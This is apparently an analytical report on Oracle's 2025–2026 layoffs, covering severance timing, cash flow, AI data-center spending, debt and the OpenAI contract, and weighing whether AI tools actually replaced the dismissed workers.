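On these figures, Oracle had about $900 million left to record on 31 August, rather than $700 million. If Oracle uses all of it, that would cover roughly 10,600 departures at fiscal 2026's average cost per departure. Oracle recorded far less over the summer than the $300 million that the press figure implies, so its accounts to 31 August can include at most a small part of the September round.

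### When Oracle records the cost and when it pays

Oracle has a standing severance policy, so it may have to record the cost of a layoff before it tells the staff. A company that designs a special package for a single layoff generally has to tell employees before it can record the cost.

The small summer charge suggests that Oracle's plans were not yet firm enough to record on 31 August. Most of the September severance probably belongs in the quarter that ended on 30 November. Oracle is due to report that quarter's results in December 2026.

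Oracle will pay much of the severance later than it records the expense. For example, a Washington employee whose job ends on 13 November and who signs the severance agreement that week is due the payment about three weeks later, in early December. That is in the third fiscal quarter, although the expense belongs in the second.

The savings are slow to appear too. The first full quarter without the Washington staff's wages probably runs from December to February.

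### Spending more than comes in

Free cash flow was negative in every quarter of fiscal 2026 and again in the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

| Billions of dollars | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | 8.1 | 8.5 | −0.4 |
| September–November 2025 | 2.1 | 12.0 | −10.0 |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 7.2 | 18.6 | −11.5 |
| March–May 2026 | 14.6 | 16.5 | −1.9 |
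| Fiscal 2026 | 32.0 | 55.7 | −23.7 |
| June–August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 |

Oracle spent more on capital projects in the summer of 2026 than in all of fiscal 2025. Its capital expenditure for fiscal 2026 was $55.7 billion, above its target of $50 billion, according to Outlook Business.

Oracle's free cash flow looks better in the two most recent quarters than in the two before partly because customers paid in advance. Large prepayments brought in $4.6 billion from March to May and $11.4 billion from June to August, and Oracle counts this money as cash from operations. Without the prepayments, free cash flow for June to August would have been about minus $16.8 billion.

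This kind of prepayment works much like a loan. An AI company that needs thousands of GPUs pays Oracle before Oracle buys them, and Oracle then owes the customer computing time. Oracle records that obligation as a liability, which shrinks as Oracle delivers the service. Because customers pay so far ahead, Oracle reports that these prepayments have a "significant financing component".

In other contracts, the customer buys the chips and Oracle installs and runs them. Oracle (2026) told investors with its annual results that the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts totaled $75 billion by June.

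Oracle therefore also publishes a "net cash outlay" for capital expenditure, which subtracts the prepayments and adjusts for short-term financing on equipment. For the summer quarter, the net outlay was $17.97 billion, which is $28.50 billion of capital expenditure minus $11.36 billion of prepayments plus $0.83 billion of short-term financing that Oracle had repaid.

### The plan for fiscal 2027 and beyond

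Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, before prepayments. The net outlay should be no more than $70 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the September call with analysts. Prepayments and the timing of equipment payments account for the difference of $20 billion to $25 billion. Oracle spent $28.5 billion over the summer, so it would have to slow to about $20 billion to $22 billion a quarter to stay within the plan.

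In June, Oracle said it expected to raise about $40 billion during the year and did not expect to issue more debt in calendar 2026. By the end of August, it had raised $20 billion of the planned total by selling new shares on the stock market.

Oracle had already raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in fiscal 2026, about twice its free cash flow shortfall. In February it said it planned to raise up to $50 billion, and it had raised $30 billion within days, according to its third-quarter results. On 31 May it held $31.9 billion in cash and marketable securities, nearly three times as much as a year before. Bloomberg's March report of a "cash crunch" makes more sense as a concern about how much Oracle still had to raise than as a sign that it was about to run out of money.

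In its annual report, Oracle said it expected capital expenditure to keep rising in fiscal 2027 "and in the following fiscal years", but gave no end date. At an investor day in Las Vegas on 28 October, it said it expected capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and fall somewhat in fiscal 2029, according to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Oracle also expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029.

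Oracle also capped the additional money it will raise from fiscal 2027 to 2030 at $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt. The cap excludes the $20 billion of shares it had already sold and any new borrowing that replaces old debt. The capped amount equals the unraised half of the $40 billion announced in June, and Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer, called it the final amount for this round of investment.

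Going from minus $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026 to $30 billion in fiscal 2029 would be an improvement of about $54 billion. Even if TD Cowen's estimate is right, savings from the layoffs would supply less than a fifth of that. The rest would have to come from customers' payments for finished data centers and from lower spending on new ones.

### How much the layoffs save

The Next Web gives TD Cowen's estimate as $8 billion to $10 billion in extra cash flow a year. It puts the job cuts since March at up to 30,000, the same number as in the bank's earlier forecast. If the bank assumed 30,000 departures, each would have to save an average of $267,000 to $333,000 a year to reach that estimate.

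That is more than Oracle appears to spend on an average employee. In fiscal 2026 it spent $24.8 billion on research and development, sales and marketing, services, and administration. About 113,000 people worked in those areas at the end of the year, which gives $219,000 each. The true cost of an employee is lower, because the workforce was larger earlier in the year and the $24.8 billion also covers things like computer equipment, as well as stock awards, which use no cash when Oracle grants them.

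Even at $219,000 each, 30,000 departures would save $6.6 billion a year, and a net reduction of 21,000 jobs would save $4.6 billion. TD Cowen's figure therefore looks too high for payroll savings alone. The bank may have assumed that Oracle would cut unusually well-paid staff, or it may have included other savings.

The accounts show a smaller effect. Spending in the same four areas, excluding stock awards, fell from $5.07 billion in the summer quarter of 2025 to $4.65 billion a year later. That decline of $415 million a quarter equals about $1.7 billion a year.

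This estimate could understate the savings. It leaves out the people who run Oracle's cloud and support its software, because Oracle reports their pay in the same line as data center costs. It also assumes that spending would otherwise have stayed flat, when pay normally rises. If spending in the four areas would have grown by 5 percent without the cuts, the saving is about $2.7 billion a year.

The table compares these estimates with planned capital expenditure for fiscal 2027. The payback period is how long the savings take to equal the cost of the job cuts. The September row assumes 5,000 to 10,000 departures at $219,000 each, so it is more likely to be too high than too low.

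| Estimate | Annual saving | Share of capital expenditure | Cost of the cuts | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD Cowen | $8–10 billion | 8–11% | $2.8 billion | 3–4 months |
| Fall in spending in four areas | $1.7 billion | 2% | $1.9 billion | 14 months |
| Same, if spending would have grown 5% | $2.7 billion | 3% | $1.9 billion | 9 months |
| September round | $1.1–2.2 billion | 1–2% | $0.7 billion | 4–8 months |

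The layoffs look like a good investment for Oracle on any of these estimates, because the savings continue after they have covered the cost. This assumes the company can do without the work or get it done more cheaply. If it has to rehire or pay contractors, the savings will take longer to cover the cost.

Oracle may also be spending part of the savings on other staff. Employee-related expenses in research and development rose by $234 million in fiscal 2026, even though the whole company ended the year with 13 percent fewer people. Raises, expensive new hires and the timing of the March layoffs, late in the fiscal year, could have contributed. The increase doesn't include severance, which Oracle records separately.

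### Paying for data centers or protecting margins

Many news reports describe the job cuts as a way to pay for data centers. The Next Web writes that Oracle is putting the savings directly into construction. This is partly true, because saving on wages reduces the amount Oracle has to borrow. Oracle wrote in its annual report that investments in its cloud business had offset some of the savings from the restructuring plan.

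But the savings are small next to Oracle's other sources of money. In the summer quarter, new shares brought in $19.9 billion and customer prepayments $11.4 billion, while lower spending in the four areas saved $0.4 billion. Oracle also paid $1.6 billion in dividends that quarter. If it had cut jobs mainly because it was short of money for construction, reducing the dividend would have freed up money faster, although it might have upset the investors buying the new shares.

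Maxson gave a different reason on the September call, telling analysts that "simplification and efficiency actions" were helping to protect margins, according to Stanciuc. Oracle's adjusted operating margin is its operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding the costs of stock awards, restructuring and the amortization of intangible assets. Savings from a layoff therefore improve the margin, but severance doesn't reduce it because it counts as a restructuring cost.

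The new data centers were putting pressure on the margin. Oracle has to pay for a site's power, rent and equipment while the site is starting up, before the customer pays the full contract price. According to Zacks, Maxson warned in June that these costs would probably lower gross margin, which measures profit before costs such as sales and research, in fiscal 2027.

In the summer quarter, Oracle's cloud and software costs rose 77 percent from a year earlier, while revenue rose only 30 percent. The adjusted margin held at 42 percent. Analysts had expected 40.8 percent, according to Newsquawk's *Oracle (ORCL) Q1 2027 (USD)*.

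Revenue growth did more than the job cuts to keep the margin steady. Spending on research, sales, services and administration fell from 34 percent of revenue to 24 percent. Revenue growth alone would have accounted for about eight of those ten percentage points, and lower spending accounted for the other two. Without the spending reduction, the margin would have been about 40 percent, and Oracle would have missed the analysts' forecast instead of beating it.

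The layoffs therefore helped the margin much more than the construction budget, where savings of $0.4 billion compare with spending of $28.5 billion. Maxson's explanation fits the numbers better, although a finance chief has good reason to emphasize margins to investors.

Protecting margins can still help pay for data centers indirectly, by supporting the share price. In June, when Oracle shares closed at about $175, the company would have had to sell about 114 million shares to raise $20 billion. By 12 September the price had fallen about 16 percent, and raising the same amount would have taken about 136 million. Each time Oracle sells more shares, existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company, including Larry Ellison, who owns nearly 40 percent. On 22 June, Ellison adopted a plan that let him sell up to 50 million of his own shares by 24 October.

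### Debt, interest and credit ratings

Oracle's borrowings rose from $92.6 billion in May 2025 to $129.5 billion a year later. They fell to $125.3 billion by 31 August 2026, after it repaid $4.2 billion. These figures do not include what Oracle owes on leases. It has also signed leases that have not yet started, which are not on its balance sheet.

Oracle paid more to borrow as its debt grew. It pays 5.95 percent interest on the 30-year notes it sold in September 2025 and 6.70 percent on those it sold in February 2026. The rate on new ten-year notes rose from 5.20 to 5.70 percent between the two sales. The February notes with terms of five years or longer cost Oracle about $130 million more a year than they would have at the September rates. Lenders' doubts about Oracle may explain only part of the increase, because market interest rates also change.

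Interest expense for the summer quarter was $1.43 billion, about $505 million more than a year earlier. That increase was larger than the $415 million drop in spending in the four staff-heavy areas.

Depreciation, the cost of equipment spread over the years of its use, is rising faster still. It almost doubled in fiscal 2026 to $7.62 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the summer quarter it was $3.16 billion, up from $1.35 billion a year earlier, an increase of more than four times the saving from the cuts.

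Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay. The higher grades are called investment grade, and some large investors are not allowed to hold debt rated below that level. A company that loses its investment-grade rating usually pays more interest. At the October investor day, Oracle listed an investment-grade rating among its priorities, along with paying dividends and funding growth.

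Oracle also set a target of keeping its debt minus its cash below 3.5 times its annual adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, starting in fiscal 2029. A simple calculation from its accounts gives a ratio of about 2.7 at the end of May 2026, excluding leases, so the target either includes leases or leaves room for more debt.

### The contracts and OpenAI

Oracle justifies borrowing so much by saying that customers have already signed for the capacity. Its remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, reached $664 billion on 31 August, $26 billion more than in May. It signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts over the summer. Oracle (2026) said the way it structured these contracts meant they did not change its plans to raise capital.

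Oracle expects to turn about half of the RPO into revenue within three years, according to AlphaSense. That would average roughly $110 billion a year, compared with total revenue of $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle can earn the money from these signed contracts only as it finishes the data centers, so it has to keep building.

A large part of Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO) depends on OpenAI. If Oracle had not yet earned any revenue from the companies' $300 billion deal, OpenAI would account for about 45 percent of the RPO. Oracle does not break down the RPO by customer in its quarterly results, so the actual share could be different.

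Under the contract, Oracle had by September handed over three-quarters of the planned capacity at its campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. But if OpenAI became unable to pay, Oracle would still owe its lenders and landlords, and no plausible round of layoffs could make up for the lost revenue.

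Oracle could try to rent the capacity to someone else. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, told analysts that customers were using 97.9 percent of its GPUs. When contracts ended during the summer quarter, he said, Oracle renewed or resold the capacity for 20 percent more, and most of those chips were at least four years old. This is good evidence of strong demand in 2026, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a customer of OpenAI's size gave up its capacity all at once, perhaps when other AI companies were cutting back too.

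Maxson said each data center project starts to generate a lot of cash soon after it is fully running, because Oracle has already paid for the construction. Even if that is true, the company as a whole could still lose cash because it keeps starting new projects. Oracle will also eventually have to replace the chips, which would lower the return on sites that look very profitable in their first years.

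### How investors reacted

Oracle's share price moved sharply several times in 2026, mostly on news about its growth and spending. On 10 March it rose nearly 10 percent in after-hours trading, even though free cash flow over the previous twelve months had been minus $24.7 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Cloud infrastructure revenue had grown by 84 percent. The financial results are a more likely reason for the rise than the planned job cuts, which Bloomberg had reported five days earlier.

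Oracle's shares fell in June even though its results beat expectations. The company forecast more capital expenditure for fiscal 2027 than analysts had expected and said it would raise another $40 billion. The shares dropped 8.9 percent after hours, according to Outlook Business, or about 7 percent according to The Next Web, which may have taken the price at a different time. The shares had risen 35 percent in the previous three months, so investors may already have been expecting good results.

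The October forecast instead raised Oracle's share price. Before the investor day, analysts had generally expected free cash flow to still be negative in fiscal 2029. Oracle promised at least $30 billion that year and a limit on new fundraising, and its shares rose by as much as 14 percent during the day (Dina, 2026, *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*) before closing 10.7 percent higher.

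Oracle kept its revenue and profit targets for fiscal 2030 unchanged, although some analysts had hoped it would raise them. The outlook for cash and spending had changed, which is probably why the shares rose. Even after the rise, the shares were worth less than half as much as at the company's previous investor event, in October 2025.

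## Whether AI took over the work

Oracle told investors in June 2026 that its use of AI had already reduced its workforce, but it did not say how many jobs or which teams were affected. Executives were most specific about software development, where they said AI coding tools let smaller teams build more. However, research and development accounts for only a third of the fall in headcount, and the best-known story of AI replacing a whole team comes from an anonymous source.

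### What Oracle wrote in its annual report

Oracle made the statement in the "risk factors" section of its annual report, where a US company lists what could harm its business. Under a heading about the disruption restructurings can cause, Oracle wrote that it had adjusted its workforce in response to changes in management, products and strategy, as well as performance issues, acquisitions and other considerations. It added that its adoption of AI had "resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce".

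The list of causes is standard wording and reveals little about any one year. Oracle had given the same list in its fiscal 2025 annual report, but without the sentence about AI.

Because that sentence is in the past tense, it is good evidence that AI led to some reductions. Investors can sue a company for presenting something as a mere possibility when it has already happened, so Oracle had a legal reason to disclose any job losses that AI had caused. It also had a reason not to invent them, because a false statement in an annual report can lead to lawsuits too.

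Oracle's sentence about "reductions to our workforce" does not show how many jobs AI eliminated. It would be equally true if the number were 200 or 15,000. The phrase could include vacancies that Oracle left open after people resigned, as well as layoffs.

Some news reports went further than Oracle did. Cyprus Mail (2026), carrying a Reuters story, wrote that AI had "partly" driven the restructuring, which is a fair summary. But TechSpot's *Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, admits AI is reducing its workforce* gave AI "a big role". The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) called the filing an admission that AI was replacing jobs "at scale", though Oracle gave no indication of scale.

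Oracle also wrote in the notes to its accounts that its restructuring plan would improve efficiency partly through "the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions". When it first described the plan in 2025, it mentioned acquisitions but not AI. Management enlarged the plan during the year, so AI may have been a reason for the later cuts but not the earlier ones. Or Oracle may just have changed how it described the cuts.

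Elsewhere in the annual report, Oracle wrote that most of the plan's initiatives supported its emphasis on developing and selling cloud products. By its own account, the main reason was a change in what it sells. AI could also have contributed, because a team working on an older product might lose jobs for both reasons.

In 2025 Oracle warned that restructurings could "temporarily" reduce productivity, and in 2026 it removed the word "temporarily". In another warning, it added that AI tools may require new skills and that it might fail to retrain its current employees. Oracle did not report that AI had caused either problem.

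### What executives said about coding tools

On 10 March 2026, three weeks before that month's layoff emails, Oracle gave its clearest account of how AI could reduce jobs. In its quarterly results, Oracle (2026) wrote that AI models had become so efficient at generating code that the company had been reorganizing product development into smaller groups. It said the technology was "enabling us to build more software in less time with fewer people". Oracle added that it was building more subscription software, for more industries, at a lower cost.

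Mike Sicilia, who runs Oracle with Clay Magouyrk, told analysts that day that Oracle was using coding tools and smaller engineering teams to build new products, according to CRN's *Oracle Q3 Earnings* (2026). These included a website generator that Oracle had used for Oracle.com. Larry Ellison said the tools let Oracle build a full set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for health care and financial services.

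The executives were also responding to a worry that if AI makes software cheap to write, customers might build their own instead of subscribing to Oracle's. Some people called this the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service", the industry's name for subscription software. Fortune reported that Oracle's shares had fallen roughly 20 percent since the start of the year and that its executives repeatedly denied that its business software was at risk. Ellison said the SaaSpocalypse applied to other companies. The claim that AI had made Oracle's engineers more productive supported the executives' argument to investors, which is a reason to want figures behind the claim.

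Oracle published no team sizes, release times or number of new applications in its March statement, and its annual accounts allow only a rough check. Research and development ended the year with 7,000 fewer people, but spending on it rose 4 percent to $10.3 billion. The increase included $132 million more for computer equipment and the higher staff costs already described. The cost per application may still have fallen if Oracle built many more of them, and the March layoffs came too late to save much that year.

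The change in headcount by line of business is more informative. The table compares the two annual reports.

| Line of business | May 2025 | May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 50,000 | 43,000 | −7,000 (−14%) |
| Services | 37,000 | 34,000 | −3,000 (−8%) |
| Sales and marketing | 31,000 | 25,000 | −6,000 (−19%) |
| Cloud and software operations | 29,000 | 26,000 | −3,000 (−10%) |
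| Administration | 12,000 | 11,000 | −1,000 (−8%) |
| Hardware | 3,000 | 2,000 | −1,000 (−33%) |

The hardware percentage is unreliable because Oracle rounds its figures to the nearest thousand.

Research and development accounted for a third of the jobs lost, but it had employed nearly a third of the staff, so it shrank only slightly faster than the company as a whole. If coding tools had been the main cause, developers should have made up a much larger share of the losses. Even if AI caused all 7,000 of those losses, another 14,000 jobs were lost elsewhere. AI can do some sales and support tasks too, but in March Oracle credited it with shrinking only the product development teams.

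### The 47 database administrators

Database administrators back up a company's databases, speed up slow ones and respond when something fails. Time reported that AI agents took over the work of 47 database administrators at an Oracle unit in Austin, leaving three senior architects to supervise, according to The Next Web, which could not verify the example from Oracle's disclosures.

investingLive (2026) published the same numbers on 12 March, before that month's layoffs, and attributed them to an unnamed source. If Time's account comes from the same person, the two reports share a single source. The Next Web also wrote that "the company" had described replacing entire database teams with AI agents. Oracle's statement on 10 March was about product development and did not mention administrators.

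Other claims in the investingLive article have proved wrong. It reported that layoffs could reach 45,000 and that Oracle had publicly confirmed 20,000 to 30,000. Oracle had not confirmed any number, and its headcount fell by about 21,000 over the whole fiscal year. The article also reported severance of up to 18 months' salary and faster vesting of stock. Oracle's standard US policy caps severance at 26 weeks, and in March the company refused to let stock vest early. The claim about one team in Austin could still be true, but nobody else has confirmed it, and these errors make the article a poor basis for it.

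The article's sources said Oracle had tested AI agents for about eight months on maintenance, performance and checking backups. They cited internal figures suggesting that the tools handled about 94 percent of database issues before a person had to step in. Three of 47 people reportedly remained, about the same share as the 6 percent of issues the tools did not handle.

The match between the two numbers is suspiciously neat. It makes sense only if every problem takes the same amount of work, but the ones software can't solve are likely to take the longest. Oracle might have planned the staffing that way, or someone might have calculated one number from the other. The article is also inconsistent about what the tools did. Its summary mentions only detecting 94 percent of issues, which would still leave administrators to fix them, while the main text mentions addressing them as well.

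Much of this work suits automation. In predictions for 2019 that Oracle published, Anuj Mohan of the company Data Intensity said that midlevel administrators spent most of their time on backups, monitoring and alerts. Mohan expected self-managing databases to take over many of these tasks, but also expected new opportunities for administrators, as had happened with earlier tools.

Software companies have promised before that customers would not need database administrators. Voice of the DBA's *The DBA is Dead; Long Live the DBA* (2026) recalls that Microsoft made this promise when it marketed SQL Server 7 in the late 1990s. Ellison and Oracle made similar promises about versions of Oracle's database. The blogger kept working with SQL Server and has had a long career. Those failed promises are weak evidence about the AI agents of 2026, which can handle a much wider range of tasks, but they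 are a good reason to ask who is doing the work now as well as what the tools can do.

Even if the story is entirely accurate, it accounts for only 44 jobs, about 0.2% of a 21,000-job reduction.

### The cuts at Oracle Health

The Next Web reported that Oracle's deepest cuts of fiscal 2026 were at Oracle Health, where the company dismissed 8,000 to 10,000 people, according to an estimate by TD Cowen. If the estimate is right, dismissals at this unit equal 38 to 48 percent of the company's net reduction in headcount.

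Oracle does not publish a headcount for Oracle Health, and the official notices give little support for a number that large. The spring notice for Kansas City listed 539 jobs. Oracle had just over 6,000 employees there in 2024, so at least a quarter of the cuts, and probably far more, would have had to be elsewhere. TD Cowen published its company-wide estimate before the March layoffs began, so its figure for Oracle Health may also be a forecast.

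There is better evidence that Oracle Health lost many people, though the exact number is unclear. Oracle laid off employees from the unit in September 2025, March 2026 and September 2026.

These job losses can be explained without AI. A company that buys another often ends up with duplicate finance departments, sales forces and computer systems. Oracle's workforce in Kansas City had shrunk well before the company attributed any job losses to AI. Oracle Health also faces large competitors, including Epic Systems, which Oracle names in its annual report.

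AI may still have contributed to the layoffs. If coding tools let Oracle build health care software with fewer engineers, as Ellison's remarks suggest, it would need fewer people from the old Cerner teams. But The Next Web does not identify any Oracle Health team whose work an AI tool took over.

The same article reported that Oracle had largely spared its cloud infrastructure and AI teams and had expanded some of them. That is hard to reconcile with the August 2025 layoffs, which began in the cloud unit, unless Oracle later hired enough people to replace those it had cut. In September 2026, Oracle again laid off cloud infrastructure staff.

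### Output and quality after the cuts

If AI took over the work, the work should still be getting done. Oracle's revenue rose 17 percent in fiscal 2026, but much of the increase came from renting out computing power, which depends mainly on new data centers. Revenue excluding cloud infrastructure is a fairer measure. It grew from $47.2 billion to $49.3 billion, or about 4 percent, while the workforce shrank by 13 percent. Part of that growth came from changes in exchange rates.

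Revenue is a weak test because it reacts slowly. About $19.8 billion of the total came from support contracts for software that customers had already bought. Oracle warned investors that a decline in cloud sales may not be immediately visible either, because the company generally spreads subscription revenue over the length of the contract. The people it dismissed on 31 March had also already worked ten months of the fiscal year.

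The services business offers a more direct test because customers pay for the work its consultants do. Its revenue rose 10 percent while its headcount fell 8 percent. At constant exchange rates, Oracle spent $54 million less on services employees but $37 million more on outside contractors. Contractors may therefore have done some of the work employees used to do, although some of the extra spending on them could have gone toward the additional business.

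Rhos Dyke, who founded the Oracle consulting firm Acropolis Advisors, told Millward that the September layoffs could send more work to firms like his. Dyke also thought Oracle might be showing signs that AI was replacing some of its engineers' work. Both could be true of different jobs, but if a customer hires a consulting firm because Oracle's specialist is gone, a person is still doing that work.

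Large customer projects continued after the spring layoffs. CXM's *Oracle Earnings CX Analysis* (2026) reported that more than 300 customers started using Oracle's Fusion business applications between March and May. Oracle was also supporting 14 US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centers, with 29,000 clinicians. Such projects take a long time to prepare, so the people who did much of the work may have left before launch. The number of launches also doesn't measure how well the systems run. Oracle's quarterly results don't include the outage rates, software defects or support waiting times that would allow a proper comparison.

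The remaining staff show some signs of strain. In fiscal 2025, 83 percent of employees answered Oracle's annual survey. For fiscal 2026 Oracle gave a count instead, "more than 105,000", which is 65 to 75 percent of employees, depending on how many people it employed at the time. Lower morale could explain the drop, but so could layoffs while the survey was open.

Existing employees also filled only 20 percent of Oracle's open positions above entry level, down from 29 percent the year before. If Oracle had been retraining people whose tasks AI had taken over, that share would more likely have risen.

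### Three explanations compared

The three main explanations for the job cuts are that AI now does the work, that Oracle is saving on wages to help pay for data centers, and that it is trimming weak and overlapping units. Each would lead to a different pattern of cuts.

| Explanation | Jobs most likely to go | Timing | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work | Coding, routine administration and support | After the tools are in use | Holds up without contractors or replacement hires |
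| Savings for data centers | Any, especially well-paid ones | When cash is short or a new budget period begins | May suffer |
| Trimming units | Slow-selling products and duplicate functions | After acquisitions or changes in strategy | Falls in the trimmed units, holds up elsewhere |

The range of jobs cut best fits a savings target. Every line of business shrank, and in September Oracle dismissed a program manager who worked on getting broken GPUs back into service. AI software can help diagnose a faulty chip, but Oracle needs more of this work as it builds data centers. That dismissal is hard to explain as an effort to trim a weak unit, although Oracle could have had reasons specific to the person or team.

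Trimming explains the cuts at Oracle Health well and may also explain those in sales and marketing. Oracle's revenue from new software licenses fell 9 percent in fiscal 2026, so the company may have needed fewer people to sell them.

AI is most plausible as a cause of the layoffs in engineering and technical support. Two of the people Millward found had described using AI at Oracle. A support engineer used ChatGPT, Claude and other models to analyze logs and resolve difficult cases faster, and a security engineer listed automation with OpenAI's Codex. Tools like these could let a smaller team handle the same number of cases, but neither example is evidence that the software could do the job without the engineer.

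The timing of the cuts is mixed evidence that AI took over the work. Oracle laid off thousands of people in March 2025 and approved its current restructuring plan that summer, before it credited AI with any cuts. It had recorded $982 million in restructuring costs by the end of February 2026, including $156 million in the last three months, according to CRN. The other $826 million, nearly half of the full year's cost, came before December 2025. AI could have contributed to those earlier cuts, because Oracle said in March, when it wrote about coding tools, that it "had been" reorganizing its teams, but it gave no dates.

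Oracle's managers reportedly had to reduce payroll before 1 September 2026, the start of a fiscal quarter. The deadline suggests that Oracle cut jobs to meet a budget, because improvements in AI tools don't follow a company's accounting schedule. But Oracle may have let several months of productivity gains from AI accumulate and then cut the jobs in one round.

The wage savings helped Oracle's profit margin much more than its construction budget, so pressure to cut costs describes the cash motive better than the need to pay for data centers.

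Ford reported that Oracle planned to aim some of the March cuts at roles it expected to need less because of AI. That expectation doesn't show that AI was already doing the work. If it is wrong, Oracle will have to rehire, pay contractors, give the remaining staff more to do or let the work fall behind.

The explanations also overlap within a single decision. If Oracle told a manager to cut a budget by 10 percent, the manager might choose a team whose product sells badly, or one where coding tools have freed up some time. The budget would determine how many people lose their jobs, while AI and weak sales would affect which people. An employee who was laid off could truthfully blame the budget, AI or weak sales.

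Cost pressure best explains the overall size and timing of the layoffs, and Oracle's acquisitions and move to the cloud help explain where many of them fell. AI probably contributed to the loss of 7,000 research and development jobs, but Oracle hasn't published enough for outsiders to tell whether it caused a few hundred of those losses or most of them.

### Layoffs attributed to AI across the economy

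Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, less than half of one percent of all US layoffs and discharges, which typically number well over a million a month.

A count like this depends on what companies choose to say. Oracle mentioned AI as a reason for job cuts in its annual report but not in its Washington layoff notices. It would be wrong to count none of the cuts as due to AI, as a researcher relying on the notices would, or to attribute the whole fall of 9,000 in Oracle's US headcount to AI, which would add more than 4 percent to Goldman's total.

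The count also leaves out jobs that companies never fill. Revelio's chief economist thought the fall in hiring mattered more than the rise in layoffs in Washington, and the same may be true more broadly. If AI mainly leads companies to hire fewer junior developers, it could change the software job market a great deal while causing few layoffs.

Broader layoff totals don't show whether AI took over the work. By late June, Layoffs.fyi had counted only about 3,000 fewer layoffs in 2026 than in all of 2025, according to TechSpot. The site counts layoffs for every reason, so the rise could come from AI, spending on data centers or weak sales.

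Some economists doubt that AI has caused any job losses. TechSpot cites Torsten Sløk of the investment firm Apollo, who found "zero evidence" of them, and treats Oracle's annual report as evidence to the contrary. Both could be right. Oracle's US headcount fell by 9,000 in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs, which is far too small a change to show up in national employment figures, so AI could have reduced jobs at several large companies without a visible effect on the national total. Oracle's sentence is also limited evidence against Sløk's finding because it doesn't include a number.

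### The charge that AI is a cover story

Critics suspect that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Gizmodo, covering Oracle's March results, called the claim that AI has made workers unnecessary the industry's "go-to narrative." Blaming AI makes a company sound modern and efficient, and spares it from sounding badly run by admitting that it hired too many people or spent too much. Oracle had another reason to favor this explanation because it sells AI products and computing power for AI.

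The Next Web took the opposite view of Oracle's annual report, arguing that Oracle's lawyers must have been comfortable putting the claim in a document for regulators, where a false statement has consequences. It also pointed out that most companies instead call their layoffs "restructuring" and describe AI as a help to workers. If that is right, counts based on what companies say will miss some layoffs that AI caused.

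The legal argument has limited force here because Oracle's sentence is so general. If even one team shrank because of AI, the sentence would be true, so it would be very hard to prove false.

Oracle told investors about AI and smaller teams in March and June, but in the published text of its September email to dismissed staff, it mentioned only "current business needs" and organizational change. If Oracle had wanted to use AI as an excuse for the layoffs, it would probably have done so with the people losing their jobs. Instead, it made the argument to investors, for whom smaller teams mean higher profits. That gave Oracle little reason to play the claim down, though it may still be true.

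Companies' actions after a layoff are better evidence of whether AI took over the work than their explanations are. TechSpot cites a study that found about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI either rehired some of them or regretted the decision. The other two-thirds apparently did neither, so many of those replacements may have worked. Oracle has kept hiring for AI and data center jobs, which are mostly different from the ones it cut. If it starts advertising for the same kinds of developers, support engineers and database administrators it dismissed, that would be a strong sign that AI had not taken over their work.
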